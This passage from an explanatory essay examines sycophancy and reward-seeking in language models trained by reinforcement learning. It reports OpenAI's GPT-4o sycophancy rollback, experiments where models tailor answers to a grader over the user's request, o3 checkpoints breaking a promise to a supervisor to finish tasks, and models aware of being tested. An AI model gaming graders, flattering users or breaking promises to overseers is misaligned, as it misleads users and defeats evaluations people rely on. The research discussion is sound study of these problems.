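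The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model). On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test partly repeated the training signal, so it was a less independent check than it appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. If users give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, a policy trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them. Testing on new users doesn't correct this, just as new prompts don't correct a reward model's mistakes. The offline evaluations were more independent but did not cover the behaviour that had changed. Several favourable results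 may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem.

The timing of feedback also mattered, because a flattering reply can please someone at first but serve them badly over a month. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

One case can't show how often this happens. OpenAI changed several things at once and gave no results that separate their effects. It is also unclear whether the policy had trained for too long. The reward may have had the wrong balance from the start, in which case an earlier checkpoint would have been less sycophantic only because it had learned less overall.

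The case is also weak evidence that testers' unease reliably signals a bad update. Judging that would require knowing how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. OpenAI nevertheless decided to give such impressions more weight. It said it would block releases over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good, and it added sycophancy tests to its release process. Those tests should help catch another sycophantic update, but not a fault nobody has thought to measure.

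### Policies that model their grader

The policies in Wen and colleagues' experiment could have learned to mislead people by trial and error. A more capable model might instead form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them, which would fit Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their tests, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

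Reward-seeking is hard to measure, because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the developer's aims whenever the two agree. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what the model believed:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite style.
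2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and compare how often they use the first style.

If the first copy uses that style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's, because a model told only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too and adopt the style to please them.

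The team applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during reinforcement learning, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps for pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little.

A second test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task that it could finish only with that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of broken promises:

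| What the documents say the grader rewards | Earlier checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |

A developer who tested both checkpoints only when the model believed honesty was rewarded would conclude that honesty had improved. The other row shows the opposite, so honesty can appear to rise or fall between the same two checkpoints depending on what the model believes about the test.

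There is good evidence that the method measures what it is meant to. Højmark and colleagues trained copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each copy had been trained to please. A copy trained to exploit its tests had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

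The o3 results apply to the programming tasks tested and may not extend to conversation or to models that have had safety training. They may not hold for every reinforcement-learning run either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

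Reward-seeking would undermine a held-out evaluator differently from shared training data. An ordinary policy finds its reward model's mistakes through the scores it receives, so exploiting a mistake that only the training reward model makes does not raise its score from a second evaluator. A reward-seeking policy could instead act on a general idea of what graders reward. It could then score well with an evaluator it had never trained against, provided that evaluator looked like a grader and rewarded what the policy expected. Rotating LLM judges would give little protection, since the policy could aim for what they all reward.

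Reading the policy's reasoning won't always reveal that it is aware of being graded. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor on the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

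*Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a mathematical toy model, that more varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a run makes 1,000 updates, split evenly among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds, about 100 updates can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind. With 100 kinds, only about 10 can. In both cases, all 1,000 can reinforce a habit of asking what the grader wants.

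In the toy model, reward-seeking could dominate even if it was very unlikely at first, as long as training was diverse enough. If this holds for real models, developers face a trade-off, because adding new tasks and graders is also a common way to stop a policy from relying on narrow tricks. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues propose a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. This could help to test such arguments.

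### Checkable answers, more time and later judgements

One solution is to train and test on tasks whose answers a program can check. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness, accuracy improved and the policies' wrong answers misled raters far less often. But the check has to be thorough. Their programming reward, which used two tests, was also automatic, and the policy learned to pass the tests without solving the problem. Even a sound check on some tasks doesn't show how a reward-seeking policy behaves on tasks that lack such a check.

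For open-ended writing and advice, a program can check only parts of an answer, such as whether a quotation appears in the source or a sum is right. These checks would catch some of the invented evidence in the reading task, but they can't determine whether an essay is persuasive for good reasons or whether someone should leave their job.

Raters with more time should catch more errors, and the correct answers in the reading task came from people with no time limit. However, the judgements behind the task-specific reward model were also made without a time limit, and the policy trained on it still became more misleading to raters who had three minutes. Careful labels in the training data therefore don't make quick ratings safe to use for stopping. Rating 2,200 comparisons would also take 1,100 hours at half an hour each, compared with 110 hours at three minutes each.

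A language model could make careful review easier by writing tests for a program, criticising an answer or debating another model in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant may also miss the same errors as the reward model if the two share their pretraining. Extra time and assistance suit open-ended work better than automatic checks do, because a careful reader can find false claims, contradictions and missing caveats in an essay or a piece of advice. They help less with sycophancy, because a rater who enjoys being agreed with may still enjoy it after half an hour of review.

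People can also judge an answer after they know how things turned out, which works best for advice. Someone who asked whether to confront a colleague can say a month later whether the suggestion helped, when the pleasure of being agreed with has faded. But the outcome also depends on luck and on what the person did, and many people won't report back. These judgements arrive too late to help choose a checkpoint in the current training round, but they can show whether the original raters favoured the right answers and so improve the next round's labels. They add little for a poem or a story, which may have no later outcome beyond what readers think of it.
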